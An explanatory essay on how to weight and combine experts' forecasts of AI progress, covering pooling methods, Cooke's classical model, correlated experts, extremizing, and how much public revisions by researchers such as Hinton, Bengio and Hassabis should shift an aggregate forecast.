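When someone states probabilities, the grader can correct for overconfidence directly. *A Generative Bayesian Model for Aggregating Experts' Probabilities* (Kahn, 2012) gives a formula in log odds: adjusted forecast = base rate + κ × (stated forecast − bias − base rate). An overconfident person has a κ below 1. For example, when Philip Tetlock's political experts were 90% sure of an event, it happened about 70% of the time. With a base rate of 50% and no other bias, their κ is about 0.39 (0.85/2.20), and a stated 99% becomes 85%.

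### Capability records and adoption forecasts

A good record of forecasting what AI can do is weak evidence about how quickly employers will adopt it. AI researchers' forecasts of adoption also seem to rest on little evidence. Sarma and colleagues point out that between two surveys a year apart, the median forecast for machines that outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier, while the one for full automation of labor moved 48 years earlier, from 2164 to 2116. Nothing obvious that employers did in that year would justify such a change.

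A grader can give partial credit for predictions about a related subject. If a scientist got eight of ten capability predictions right, the estimated chance that the next one is right is (7 + 8)/(20 + 10), or 50%. For an adoption forecast, the grader might count each of those ten predictions as a quarter of an observation, which gives (7 + 2)/(20 + 2.5), or 40%. The quarter is a guess, but full credit or no credit would be harder to defend.

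### Averaging probabilities

The two most common ways to combine forecasts are linear pooling and log-odds pooling, also called logarithmic pooling. In both, each forecast gets a weight w, and the weights add up to 1.

- Linear pooling averages the probabilities: p = w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ.
- Log-odds pooling averages the log odds, L = w₁L₁ + w₂L₂ + … + wₙLₙ, and converts the result back with p = 1/(1 + e^(−L)).

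*From Proper Scoring Rules to Max-Min Optimal Forecast Aggregation* (2021) gives an example in which three weather models put the chance of a hurricane hitting Miami at 10%, 25% and 70%. The first row of the table combines those forecasts with equal weights, and the other rows move the lowest forecast closer to 0%.

| Forecasts | Linear pool | Log-odds pool |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 25%, 70% | 35% | 31% |
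| 0.1%, 25%, 70% | 32% | 8% |
| 0%, 25%, 70% | 32% | 0% |

The methods give similar results for ordinary forecasts but very different ones when a forecaster is almost certain. Log-odds pooling in effect averages the forecasters' evidence, so it treats a forecast of 0.1% as a sign of very strong evidence. That is right when the forecaster has such evidence, but many scientists who said "never" about AI turned out not to have it. A grader who uses log-odds pooling should therefore limit how extreme any one forecast can be. Reading "never" as 2% would give 20% in the last row.

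It is better to average the probabilities that researchers give to each year than to average their dates, because averaging dates can produce a range that none of them thinks likely. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) gives the example of one expert who is 90% sure that a quantity lies between 0 and 1, and another who is 90% sure that it lies between 10 and 11. Averaging the ends of their ranges gives 5 to 6, which both experts think very unlikely. In the same way, if one researcher expects human-level AI between 2028 and 2032 and another expects it between 2060 and 2080, averaging their dates gives 2044 to 2056, a range in which neither expects it.

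Cooke and colleagues measured the effect of this mistake on 570 questions with known answers. Averaging the experts' medians typically produced errors 46% larger than combining their full distributions with equal weights and taking the median of the result. In one case, 48 experts estimated how many of 11,277 samples of ground beef had tested positive for salmonella. The true number was 200. The average of their medians was 533, and the median of the combined distribution was close to 200.

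### Cooke's classical model

Cooke's "classical model" is a method for testing experts before weighting them. Organizations have used it to assess nuclear safety, food-borne disease and a long volcanic eruption on the Caribbean island of Montserrat. Experts first answer questions from their own field whose answers the organizers know or soon will. For each question, an expert gives a low value that the true answer has a 5% chance of falling below, a median, and a high value that it has a 5% chance of exceeding. These values create four ranges, which should contain 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the true answers.

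The model then gives each expert two scores. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. *Calibration scoring under dependent seed variables in Cooke's Classical Model* (Calleo, 2026) sets out the calculation, which starts from T = 2N Σ s ln(s/p). N is the number of questions, s is the share of true answers that fell in each range, and p is the share expected to fall there. The chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom converts T into a probability. The information score is higher for experts who give narrower ranges. An expert's weight is proportional to the product of the two scores, and is zero if the calibration score is below a cut-off.

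The model gives overconfident experts much less weight. Suppose two experts each answer ten questions. The first expert's four ranges contain 1, 4, 4 and 1 of the true answers, which gives a T of 0.9 and a calibration score of 0.83. The second expert's ranges contain 3, 2, 2 and 3, which gives a T of 15 and a calibration score of 0.002. The second expert would need an information score about 450 times as high as the first's to get the same weight.

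Experts often differ in accuracy. Colson and Cooke, in *Expert elicitation using the classical model to validate experts*, report that fewer than a third of the experts in 33 studies were statistically accurate. In a larger collection of 49 studies, Cooke and colleagues randomly swapped answers among the members of each panel and found that luck almost certainly couldn't explain the differences, so some experts really are more accurate than others.

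### Does the model beat a plain average?

In early tests, Cooke's weights beat equal weights in 44 of 45 studies. *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis* (2022) objects that the tests used the same questions to set the weights and to check them, and that they measured success by the formula from Cooke's own model, calibration multiplied by information.

The decision analyst Robert Clemen raised the first problem in *Comment on Cooke's classical method* (Clemen 2008), and also asked whether the model gives experts a reason to report honestly on every question. He left out one question when setting the weights, then tested them on it. Cooke's weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, which could easily be chance. Lin and Cheng extended the test and found a significant advantage for Cooke's weights across 28 studies, but none in a later analysis of 40.

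Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, reply that leaving out one question biases the test against the model, because removing a question that an expert answered badly raises that expert's weight for that same question. They instead set the weights on 80% of the questions and tested them on the rest. Performance weights did better in 26 of 33 studies, and Cooke and colleagues later updated the count to 42 of 49.

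This answers the first objection but not the second, because the score was still calibration multiplied by information. In the 49 studies, equal weights had the better average calibration score, 0.54 against 0.43, and performance weights scored higher overall because they gave narrower ranges. Someone who mainly wants ranges that can be trusted might reasonably prefer equal weights. There is also some evidence for performance weights from a measure that isn't part of the score. According to Colson and Cooke, an earlier analysis by Eggstaff and colleagues found that the median from performance weights was closer to the truth in 74% of 75 million comparisons. Those comparisons reuse the answers from a few dozen studies, so they are much weaker evidence than 75 million independent comparisons would be.

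Bolger and Rowe (2015), in *There is Data, and then there is Data*, argue that only experiments can show whether weighting experts unequally is useful. A reply, *The Aggregation of Expert Judgment* (2015), objects that Bolger and Rowe's evaluation did not use the public data on experts' performance. Much of the favourable evidence comes from Cooke and his co-authors, who have a professional stake in the model, but they have published their data, so critics can check it.

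Cooke (2008) writes in *Response to discussants* that the theory requires a cut-off but doesn't fix its level. Some users set it low enough to give every expert some weight. Cooke considers this inconsistent with the theory but says it has worked well.

Calleo identifies a problem that matters more for AI, which is that the calibration score assumes the test questions are independent, when their answers often share a cause. In three social-science studies, Calleo estimates that 18 to 21 questions carried as much information as 11 to 13 independent ones. In simulations with related questions, a test that should reject 5% of well-calibrated experts rejected up to 68%. If every pair of questions has an underlying correlation of at least 0.25, no number of questions can carry more information than about 15 independent ones. Results on AI benchmarks also share a cause, so a scientist's 20 scored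 predictions about language models may carry only as much information as five or ten independent ones.

Nobody can apply Cooke's model to a laureate's old interviews, because those rarely contain ranges and different scientists answered different questions. But a forecasting organization could ask twenty leading researchers the same dozen questions about the coming year, on subjects such as chip prices, robot sales and benchmark scores. It would have usable weights within a year.

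### Why ten experts are worth fewer than ten

Averaging many forecasts cancels errors only if the errors differ. Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, worked out how much correlation reduces the benefit. Suppose n experts are equally accurate, each with an error variance of σ², and every pair of errors has correlation r. Their average has an error variance of σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n. Setting this equal to σ²/m, the variance for m independent experts, gives

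m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

This is the effective number of experts. Ten experts with r = 0.6 are equivalent to 10/6.4, or about 1.6, independent experts. Even a thousand would be equivalent to fewer than 1/0.6, or about 1.67. *How Many Forecasters Do You Really Have* (Morrison and Schmittlein, 1991) describes the value of an additional correlated expert as "usually very little".

Broomell and Budescu collect measured correlations between experts' judgments in *Why Are Experts Correlated?*. When 13 managers and sales staff at *Time* magazine forecast its annual advertising pages, their forecasts had an average correlation of 0.60. Other studies found correlations of 0.76 to 0.79 in medicine, 0.82 to 0.96 in economic modelling and 0.84 to 0.97 in sports.

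Those figures probably exaggerate the problem, because they measure correlations between forecasts and the formula needs correlations between errors. Good forecasters' answers rise and fall together because they track the same true answers. Cooke (2025), in *Wisdom or Madness*, instead compared where the true answers fell in each expert's stated distribution. The average correlation between experts across 40 panels was 0.39, which would make ten experts worth about 2.2 independent ones.

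No one has measured how strongly leading AI researchers' forecasts correlate, but there are reasons to expect a high correlation. The researchers read the same papers, test the same models and often trained in the same few laboratories. In Broomell and Budescu's model, two people who give the same weights to the same information differ only through random error. If each relies on a single, different source, their opinions correlate only as strongly as the sources do.

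Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, who work in the same organization and look at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about AI. But disagreement doesn't prove that errors are independent. Two researchers whose forecasts for human-level AI are 20 years apart can both be wrong because they failed to foresee the same breakthrough.

The source of additional opinions therefore matters more than their number. If r = 0.8 among researchers from one school of thought, ten of them are worth 1.2 independent experts. Five from that school and five from an unrelated one would be worth 2.4. Broomell and Budescu cite a similar result, that adding someone who lowers the group's average correlation can help more than adding the most accurate person available. A journalist who has interviewed three neural-network researchers would probably learn more from a chip engineer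 or a hospital manager than from a fourth such researcher.

### The case for equal weights

In theory, the best weights depend on each forecaster's accuracy and how their errors correlate, but estimated weights often do worse than a plain average. Winkler and Clemen (1992), in *Sensitivity of Weights in Combining Forecasts*, attribute much of this to the instability of the estimated weights.

When two forecasters' errors are highly correlated, small differences in accuracy can greatly change the best weights for combining their forecasts. If their typical errors are s₁ and s₂ and the errors have correlation r, the best weight on the first forecast is (s₂² − r s₁s₂)/(s₁² + s₂² − 2r s₁s₂). Suppose r is 0.9. If the two are equally accurate, each gets 50%. If the second person's errors are 10% larger, the weights become 96% and 4%. If they are 20% larger, the weights become 129% and −29%, so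 the formula subtracts part of the second forecast. A few public predictions are too little evidence to distinguish between these cases. A plain average is more stable and loses little accuracy. When the second person's errors are 10% larger, the average's typical error is only about 2% above the best possible.

Equal weights work poorly when some forecasters are much worse than others. *Uncertainty-Aware Trust Estimation for Multi-LLM Systems via Structured Expert Judgement* (2026) compared ways of weighting answers from language models. Equal averaging was competitive when every model was strong but became fragile when unreliable ones were added. Cooke's weights worked better in that case because the test questions showed which models were unreliable.

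Equal weights are the better default for prominent AI scientists. They all know the subject, and their records are too short to rank them reliably. A grader needs a good reason to weight them unequally, such as a long run of confident predictions that failed.

### Pushing the average further

Even a good average of experts' forecasts can be less extreme than it should be. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) gives the example of a coin whose chance of landing heads is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. An expert who sees one flip land heads should give the next flip a 2/3 chance of heads. If two experts both say 2/3 because they saw the same flip, the combined forecast should also be 2/3. But if they saw different flips, the coin has landed heads twice, and the combined forecast should be 3/4.

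Extremizing corrects for this by moving the average further from the base rate. On the log-odds scale, the rule is

combined forecast = base rate + a × (average forecast − base rate), with a greater than 1.

When the experts are equally good and equally correlated, a in Kahn's model is κ times the effective number of experts. For ten perfectly calibrated experts with r = 0.6, a is 1.6. But if they are as overconfident as Tetlock's experts (κ = 0.39), a falls to 0.6, and the grader should move the average towards the base rate instead. In Kahn's own example, two slightly overconfident experts (κ = 0.9) say 70% and 80%, and the base rate is 50%. Their combined forecast is 88% if they are independent. If r is 0.95, the formula gives 74%, but Kahn prints 76%, which seems to leave out the correction for overconfidence.

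The evidence for extremizing is fairly good in general. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) proves, for one common model of how forecasters' information overlaps, that a small push towards the extremes is more likely to help than hurt. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* calls log-odds pooling followed by extremizing a state-of-the-art method. But *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) shows that the right amount of extremizing shrinks as forecasters share more information, and that sometimes the opposite adjustment is better.

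It also argues that the calculation should include the base rate, which many simple rules fix at 50%. The choice of base rate can determine whether extremizing raises or lowers the forecast. If the average forecast is 30% and the base rate is 10%, the experts have found evidence for the event, and extremizing with a = 1.5 raises the forecast to 46%. With a base rate of 50%, the same calculation lowers the 30% forecast to 22%.

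The case for extremizing AI scientists' forecasts (pushing them away from 50%) is weak, because the scientists share much of their information and have often been overconfident. In the 2022 forecasting tournament, the experts gave AI an 8.6% chance of olympiad gold by 2025. Extremizing with a = 1.5 would have lowered that to 2.8% and worsened the log score from −2.45 to −3.57. This is only one event, but the experts' forecasts were also too low on the tournament's other AI benchmarks.

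### A worked case

In this invented example, a laureate says there is a 90% chance that by the end of 2029 a robot will cook a simple meal in an unfamiliar kitchen. The laureate has made two earlier scorable predictions about robots, one of which came true. The median forecast from a panel of experts is 20%, and extrapolating from success rates in past tests gives 30%.

The group rate of 35% is weighted as 20 observations, which gives 7 hits. The laureate's own record adds 1 hit from 2 earlier predictions, which count in full because both were about what robots can do. The estimate is therefore (7 + 1)/(20 + 2), or 36%, which replaces the laureate's stated 90%. It needs no further correction for early dates because the group rate already includes them.

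The panel and the trend each get 40% of the weight because panel medians and trend extrapolation were about equally accurate in the 2022 tournament. The laureate gets 20% because they are only one person and have read much the same research as the panel. In log odds, the combined forecast is 0.2 × (−0.56) + 0.4 × (−1.39) + 0.4 × (−0.85) = −1.01, or 27%. Linear pooling also gives 27%. The table shows the results of changing one choice at a time.

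| Change | Combined forecast |
|---|---|
| None | 27% |
| Both of the laureate's earlier predictions came true | 28% |
| Neither came true | 26% |
| All three forecasts get equal weight | 28% |
| The grader leaves the laureate out | 25% |
| The grader accepts the laureate's 90% as stated | 39% |
| The trend gives 15% | 20% |
| The trend gives 50% | 34% |
| Extremizing away from 50%, a = 1.5 | 18% |
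| Extremizing away from a 10% base rate, a = 1.5 | 40% |

The laureate's two old predictions make almost no difference. The trend estimate matters much more, so a journalist with limited time should check the robot tests before searching the archives for a third prediction. Extremizing can raise or lower the forecast, depending on the base rate, and nobody knows the base rate here well enough to justify extremizing.

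The laureate might also own shares in a robot maker. At worst, this means the laureate would have said "yes" anyway and the prediction is uninformative, so the grader should leave it out and report 25%. Halving the laureate's odds to allow for the shares would turn 36% into 22% and lower the combined forecast to 24%, which would make a confident "yes" count as evidence against the robot.

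## How far a public change of mind should move an aggregate forecast

When someone in a combined forecast changes their mind, the forecast needs updating, but simply replacing their old number with the new one usually moves it very little. People rarely abandon a view they have held for decades without a strong reason, so a famous scientist's reversal may justify a larger change. Whether it does depends on what the reason was and who else already knew about it.

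### Who changed their mind

According to Futurism, Geoffrey Hinton told CBS News in spring 2023 that he had until recently expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, and that it might now take "20 years or less". In May he announced he was leaving Google. *The ‘godfather of AI’ says he’s scared tech will get smarter* (Hamilton, 2023) describes him as having serious second thoughts about the results of his work.

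Hinton had long thought that computer models were weaker than the brain. MIT Sloan's *Why neural net pioneer Geoffrey Hinton is sounding the alarm on AI* reports that he changed his mind because all copies of a model can receive what one copy learns, and because models store about a thousand times as much knowledge as a person in far fewer connections than a brain has. AI Business' *A Giant in AI Leaves Google, Fearing a Coming Dystopia* says he cited GPT-4 as his main example of how smart machines could get. But TIME (2023) dates his "slow eureka moment" to February, and OpenAI didn't release GPT-4 until March, so the model probably strengthened a change that had already begun.

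Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and LeCun, moved further. He told WNYC Studios that most AI researchers had expected something like GPT-4 in perhaps 10 or 20 years and human-level intelligence in perhaps 50. In August 2023, he wrote in *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away "with 90% confidence". His reasons were ChatGPT, GPT-4 and two years of his own research on training networks to reason.

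Douglas Hofstadter had expected to wait "hundreds of years" for anything even remotely like a human mind, as Planned Obsolescence quotes him. In a podcast interview posted in June 2023, he said part of him now thought five years, part of him thought twenty, and part of him had no idea. He had reportedly expressed similar fears in private since at least 2014, so a public reversal can come years after the change of mind.

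François Chollet, who created the ARC test of abstract reasoning, became more optimistic in 2025. He had argued that making language models larger did not make them more intelligent, because their ARC scores hardly rose. Even GPT-4.5 scored only about 10%, while people score more than 95%. According to The Decoder, he sees 2024 as the turning point, when researchers began to build models that adapt to a new problem while solving it.

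Demis Hassabis, co-founder of Google DeepMind and a Nobel laureate, has revised his forecast for AGI several times. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) reports that for a long time he said it was at least five to ten years away. *从“三到五年”到“两到三年”，哈萨比斯预测通用人工智能将更快出现* (澎湃新闻, 2026) reports that he said three to five years in June 2026 and two to three in October. By AGI he means a system with all the cognitive abilities of the human mind. He has also proposed an "Einstein Test", in which an AI that has learned only the science known before 1901 must work out Einstein's discoveries of 1905 by itself.

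At least one well-known forecaster, Daniel Kokotajlo, has moved his date for AGI later. Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher and co-author of *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of rapid progress. Voss (2026), in *Former OpenAI Researcher Pushes AGI Back to 2034*, reports that Kokotajlo changed his median from 2027 to 2034 in January 2026.

| Person | Earlier view | Later view | Date of change | Stated reason |
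|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hinton | 20 to 50 years | 20 years or less | Spring 2023 | Digital networks share knowledge better than brains do |
| Bengio | Decades to centuries | 5 to 20 years | 2023 | ChatGPT, GPT-4 and his own research |
| Hofstadter | Hundreds of years | Perhaps 5 years, perhaps 20 | June 2023 | Unexpected progress in games, translation and conversation |
| Chollet | Larger language models were not leading to AGI | AGI sooner than he had thought | 2025 | Models that adapt while solving a problem |
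| Kokotajlo | 2027 | 2034 | January 2026 | Slower progress than expected |
| Hassabis | 5 to 10 years, then 3 to 5 | 2 to 3 years | October 2026 | Not clear from press reports |

Yann LeCun may not have changed his mind. In *Written Testimony of Professor Yoshua Bengio* (2023), Bengio told the US Senate that he, Hinton and LeCun all now thought human-level AI plausible within a few years to a couple of decades. While at Meta, LeCun said that AGI was "clearly not" coming in the next five years, according to The Decoder's *Meta's Yann LeCun says he expects AGI "clearly not"*. The two statements are compatible if he expected it in, say, fifteen years. In February 2026 he said that superintelligence would "possibly not" arrive in his lifetime, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *LeCun Questions Superintelligence Hype* (2026). Because superintelligence is a higher standard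 than human-level AI, this doesn't necessarily mean that he now expects human-level AI later than he did before.

How far anyone moved is hard to measure because most of the earlier views were recalled afterward. Bengio described his old estimate as "decades to centuries" in his essay, as a few decades to a century in his testimony, and as about 50 years on the radio. Hinton's old estimate appears as 20 to 50 years in one report and as 30 to 50 in Analytics India Magazine. To measure a revision, a grader needs a forecast that the person published before changing their mind.

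Hassabis's forecasts show another problem, that a predicted wait gets shorter as time passes even if the predicted date stays the same. If the middle of each range is his best guess, he expected AGI in June 2030 when he spoke in June 2026, and in April 2029 when he spoke that October. The wait fell by 18 months, but four of those months had simply passed, so he moved the date by 14. 澎湃新闻 calls the October forecast his most urgent yet. But Bove (2023), in *CEO of Google’s DeepMind says we could be ‘just a few years’*, reports that in May 2023 he thought human-level AI might be a few years away. If "a few" meant three to five, that pointed to 2026 to 2028, which is earlier than his newest dates.

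### What a change of mind can reveal

An aggregate forecast already reflects public evidence, at least roughly. A scientist's public change of mind should move it only if the change reveals something more, such as private information or a better understanding of public facts than other people have, and not if the scientist is just catching up with other people.

Private information deserves the most weight because nobody else in the group has used it. Hassabis, for example, may have seen unreleased models. Bengio told the Senate in July 2023 that his own work led him to believe researchers could be close to a breakthrough in reasoning. He was right that one was close, although it came from a different laboratory, when OpenAI released its reasoning model o1 fourteen months later. Forecasters should still have discounted his information at the time, because many researchers believe their own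 project is about to succeed.

A better interpretation of shared facts can also be valuable. Everyone in computing knew that a program can be copied exactly, but Hinton drew a new conclusion about how much faster a group of identical networks could learn than a group of people. Other forecasters can check this kind of argument themselves. If it persuades them, they should change their own forecasts, and Hinton's change of mind adds little beyond that. If they can't judge it, his long experience of comparing networks with brains is a reason to give his conclusion some weight.

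A delayed reaction to widely known evidence deserves almost no weight. Bengio writes that he first looked for ChatGPT's failures and grew more impressed over the next month or two. TIME reports that he needed all winter and much of the spring to adjust. His account is believable, but by then millions of people had used the program. A forecaster who had already taken ChatGPT into account learned from his essay mainly that Bengio had now done the same.

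How far a public change of mind should move an aggregate forecast depends partly on whether the forecast already reflects the news behind it. In 2022 it did not. Professional forecasters had predicted that the best model would score 57% on the academic test MMLU by June of that year, and the result was 68%. Planned Obsolescence also reports that AI experts surveyed in mid-2022 expected it to be years before AI could write a high-school history essay, which ChatGPT could do a few months later.

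Experts adjusted their forecasts quickly. Jacob Steinhardt, who had badly underestimated progress in 2021, made new predictions in mid-2022 for the following July, and the results fell close to the middle of his forecasts, at the 41st and 66th percentiles. In the large surveys of AI researchers, the median date was 13 years earlier in 2023 than in 2022. Moving the 2023 median further because Hinton and Bengio had changed their minds would probably have counted the evidence from ChatGPT twice.

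People often seem to delay part of their response to strong evidence. Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021), in *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, found in an experiment and in betting and financial market data that people react too much to weak evidence and too little to strong evidence. If scientists do the same, someone who sees a major breakthrough will revise their forecast too little at first. They may revise it again later without having learned anything new, and that second revision should not count as fresh evidence.

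### One forecaster in twenty

Suppose twenty forecasters give an event an average probability of 30%, and one of them moves from 10% to 50%. The plain average rises by 40/20, or 2 points, to 32%. If the forecasts are instead pooled by averaging their log odds, a combined forecast of 30% rises to about 32.4%. The forecaster's log odds rise by 2.20, from −2.20 to 0, so the average log odds rise by a twentieth of that, or 0.11, from −0.85 (30%) to −0.74 (32.4%).

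A larger move is justified only if the change of mind has a high enough likelihood ratio as evidence for the event. Moving from 30% to 40% requires a ratio of 1.56, because the odds rise from 0.43 to 0.67. Moving from 30% to 50% requires a ratio of 2.33.

The forecaster's odds rose from 1/9 to 1, as if the forecaster had seen evidence with a likelihood ratio of 9. If the forecaster judged that evidence correctly and nobody else had any of it, the group should also multiply its odds by 9. The table shows how the result changes if only part of the evidence, measured in log odds, was new to the other forecasters.

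| Share of the evidence that was new to the others | Likelihood ratio | Combined forecast |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.00 | 30% |
| 5% | 1.12 | 32.4% |
| 10% | 1.25 | 35% |
| 25% | 1.73 | 43% |
| 50% | 3.00 | 56% |
| All | 9.00 | 79% |

Log-odds pooling with equal weights is therefore the same as assuming that 5% of the evidence was new. This is too little for a scientist who has seen a secret experiment and too much for one who has only tried a popular chatbot. The range from 30% to 79% is so wide that a journalist should spend more time asking why the scientist changed their mind than choosing between the two pooling methods.

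If the person was only catching up, even the 2-point rise in the plain average doesn't really reflect new information. The other nineteen forecasters already averaged 31.05%, and the outdated 10% was lowering the overall average. An aggregator who had noticed this could have left out the old forecast, and adding the new one would then have raised the average by only about one point.

### Several people, one product launch

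The revisions by Bengio, Hinton and Hofstadter were much less independent than three separate announcements suggest. Bengio told TIME that he and Hinton had come to very similar conclusions "without talking to each other". That rules out the simplest kind of copying, but both were looking at the same models. Bengio's essay also cites a talk Hinton gave in May 2023, and Hofstadter mentioned having watched an interview with Hinton.

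Suppose three experts revise their views, and each revision alone would justify a likelihood ratio of 2. If the revisions were independent, the ratios would multiply to 8 and raise a forecast from 30% to 77%. If all three experts were reacting to the same product, the ratio would stay at 2, and the forecast would rise to only 46%. With an error correlation of 0.9, three experts are equivalent to about 1.07 independent ones, which gives 47%. An aggregator who had already updated on the product should move even less.

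Scientists who give similar ranges can also disagree about how likely those ranges are. TIME reports that Bengio and Hinton separately estimated that AI would outperform people at all tasks in 5 to 20 years. Bengio was 90% confident of his range, which leaves at most a 10% chance that it would take more than 20 years. But in a lecture at Oxford in early 2024, Hinton put the chance that AI would be smarter than people within 20 years at 50%, according to Analytics India Magazine. The two men had moved in the same direction, but a forecaster who assigned the same probability to both would have overstated their agreement.

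### Why nobody should expect to move in a known direction

A rational forecaster can expect to change their mind without expecting to move in a particular direction. If they think next year's evidence will, on average, leave them at 40%, they have reason to say 40% today. Suppose someone at 30% is waiting for a test result that will move them to 60% if it is good and 20% if it is bad. The chance of a good result must be one in four, because 0.25 × 60% + 0.75 × 20% = 30%. Mathematicians call a quantity whose expected future value equals its present value a martingale.

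The rule limits how often large reversals should happen. A calibrated forecaster who gives an event a 10% chance should later reach 50% at most one time in five, because more frequent jumps would imply that the event's chance was above 10% from the start. When many scientists who said "10%" later say "50%", the low forecasts were probably poorly calibrated. But if one unexpected invention moved them all, their reversals count as a single surprise, which even a calibrated group can have.

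Hassabis told the *Wall Street Journal* that he keeps moving his timeline closer. That's fine as a description of past changes, but if he expects to keep moving it closer, he should give the earlier date now. An aggregator shouldn't extrapolate for him, though, because three or four moves in the same direction can easily happen by chance.

A scientist who says every year that human-level AI is ten years away may be updating correctly. Suppose AI has a constant 10% chance of reaching human level each year, so the expected wait is ten years. If it doesn't arrive in the first year, which is 90% likely, the expected date moves from year 10 to year 11. If it does arrive, the date moves to year 1. The probability-weighted average is still year 10 (0.9 × 11 + 0.1 × 1 = 10), so the date will probably slip even if the forecaster is rational. After twenty years without human-level AI, however, this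 explanation is weak, because a constant 10% chance would produce such a long wait only 12% of the time.

### Testing a series of revisions

The economists Augenblick and Rabin (2021) turn the martingale rule into a test in *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*. They measure how much a person's probability moves by adding up the squared changes. They measure the uncertainty at a probability p as p(1 − p), which is greatest at 50% and zero at 0% or 100%. For a rational forecaster, the expected movement over any period equals the expected fall in uncertainty.

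For example, someone forecasting whether two coin tosses will both land heads starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 0.25 × 0.75 = 3/16. If the first coin lands tails, the probability falls to zero and stays there, for a movement of 0.25² = 1/16. If it lands heads, the probability rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, for a total movement of 0.25² + 0.5² = 5/16. Each case happens half the time, so the average movement is 3/16, the same as the initial uncertainty.

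A person who keeps changing their mind without becoming more certain will move too much by this standard. The forecaster who went from 10% to 50% moved by 0.4² = 0.16, while their uncertainty rose from 0.09 to 0.25. Someone who is right to say 10% should expect only 0.09 of total movement before the question is settled. But one case like this proves little, because the rule holds only on average.

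Augenblick and Rabin calculate how much one person's forecasts must move before they suggest irrationality. For a question that starts at 50% and is eventually settled, a rational forecaster's total movement, measured as the sum of squared changes in probability, exceeds 2.69 at most 5% of the time. Their simulations suggest the true limit is about 1.31. Even exceeding 1.31 would take 33 swings of 20 points each, and no prominent AI scientist has published nearly enough probabilities on one question to do that.

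The test also cannot reject a single forecaster for moving too little. Augenblick and Rabin describe a politician who will win an election unless they make a gaffe first. Each day without a gaffe raises their chances slightly, so an observer's forecast may rise from 50% to 100% in hundreds of tiny steps. The squares of these steps add up to almost nothing, even though the observer has done nothing wrong. Passing the test doesn't prove skill either, because someone who ignores important evidence can still pass.

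The test works better on large groups. Augenblick and Rabin applied it to more than 3,000 people who forecast nearly 300 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. Their forecasts moved 20% more than their gains in certainty justified. People whose forecasts moved a lot on one event tended to move a lot on others, so overreaction seems to be a fairly stable habit. This is a reason to discount a revision by someone who often makes large swings on other subjects, provided they state probabilities.

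AI scientists usually give dates, and to test those we also have to know the spread of the forecast. The expected squared movement of a date equals the expected fall in its variance, so if we don't know the variance, any series of dates could be rational. Hassabis moved his date by 14 months, a squared movement of 1.36 years². If "three to five years" was a 90% range on a bell curve, the variance was about 0.37 years², and this one revision produced nearly four times the squared movement he should have expected from all future revisions together. If it was only a 50% range, the variance was about 2.2 years² and the revision was unremarkable. His move is better taken as a reason not to read his ranges as 90% ranges.

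Hinton's later statements are even harder to test. In 2023 he said general-purpose AI "may be" 20 years away or less, in 2024 he gave smarter-than-human AI a 50% chance within 20 years, and in a later interview he said AGI could arrive in 10 years or less, according to Fortune. The wording changes each time, so these might be three revisions or three descriptions of the same belief. In December 2025 he did say that AI had "progressed even faster than I thought", especially at reasoning (Fortune, 2025), but the forecasters in the aggregate had seen the same progress.

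### Does a costly reversal deserve extra weight?

People who change their minds against their own interests have less reason to exaggerate. Hinton left a senior job at Google, and both he and Bengio questioned the value of work that had made them famous. Bengio writes that it is painful to think one may have contributed to something greatly destructive, and that people tend to brush such thoughts aside. Someone who has that much to lose will usually wait for strong evidence before speaking, so a public reversal suggests that their beliefs changed a good deal.

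But because reversing a position publicly is hard, scientists also tend to do it late. If a scientist needs twice as much evidence as a neutral observer to change their mind publicly, neutral observers have probably already changed theirs. The reversal's extra credibility is much more useful to an outsider who has no other way to judge the subject than to an aggregate of well-informed people.

Scientists can also give up less by changing their minds than it appears. MIT Sloan reports that Hinton, then 75, gave his age as part of the reason for leaving Google, and his warnings made him far better known to the public. Hassabis's revisions were in his company's interest, because predicting that AGI is near helps a company that is trying to build it. Scientists can also profit from keeping the same opinion. LeCun called the expectation that language models will reach human-level intelligence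 "complete BS" in April 2026, shortly after his company announced that it had raised more than $1 billion to build an alternative, according to Brown University (2026).

A large reversal might also be a sign of poor judgment. Suppose an aggregator thinks a scientist is equally likely to be a good or a poor forecaster, and that 10% of good forecasters and 30% of poor ones would need to reverse themselves so sharply. After the reversal, the chance that the scientist is a good forecaster falls from 50% to 25%. But nearly everyone was surprised in 2023. If 60% of good forecasters and 70% of poor ones had to revise their forecasts, the chance would fall only to 46%. Hinton's revision of his language-model timeline is therefore weaker evidence against his judgment than his early forecast about radiology, which few other people shared.

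Researchers who never needed to revise their forecasts deserve some credit, but they get less attention. Shane Legg has given roughly the same date for human-level AI since 2009, and a headline about that would attract few readers. Suppose that in one year 12 of 100 researchers move their dates earlier, 8 move them later and 80 leave them unchanged. If journalists report half of the moves to earlier dates, a quarter of the moves to later dates and one in twenty of the unchanged forecasts, readers will see six, two and four stories respectively. Half of the stories will be about researchers who now expect AI sooner, though only 12% of the researchers moved that way.

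Articles also repeat old opinions as if they were new. In October 2026, *Quote of the day by ARC Prize co-founder François Chollet* (Afifi-Sabet, 2026) repeated Chollet's remark that OpenAI had set back progress towards AGI by five to ten years. Chollet said this in 2024, before his revision. Voss's article, from the same month, combined that remark with Kokotajlo's revision from January and a survey from March 2025 in which 76% of 475 AI researchers doubted that scaling up current methods would lead to AGI. The newest of these was already nine months old, though a reader could take all three as new reasons to expect AGI later.

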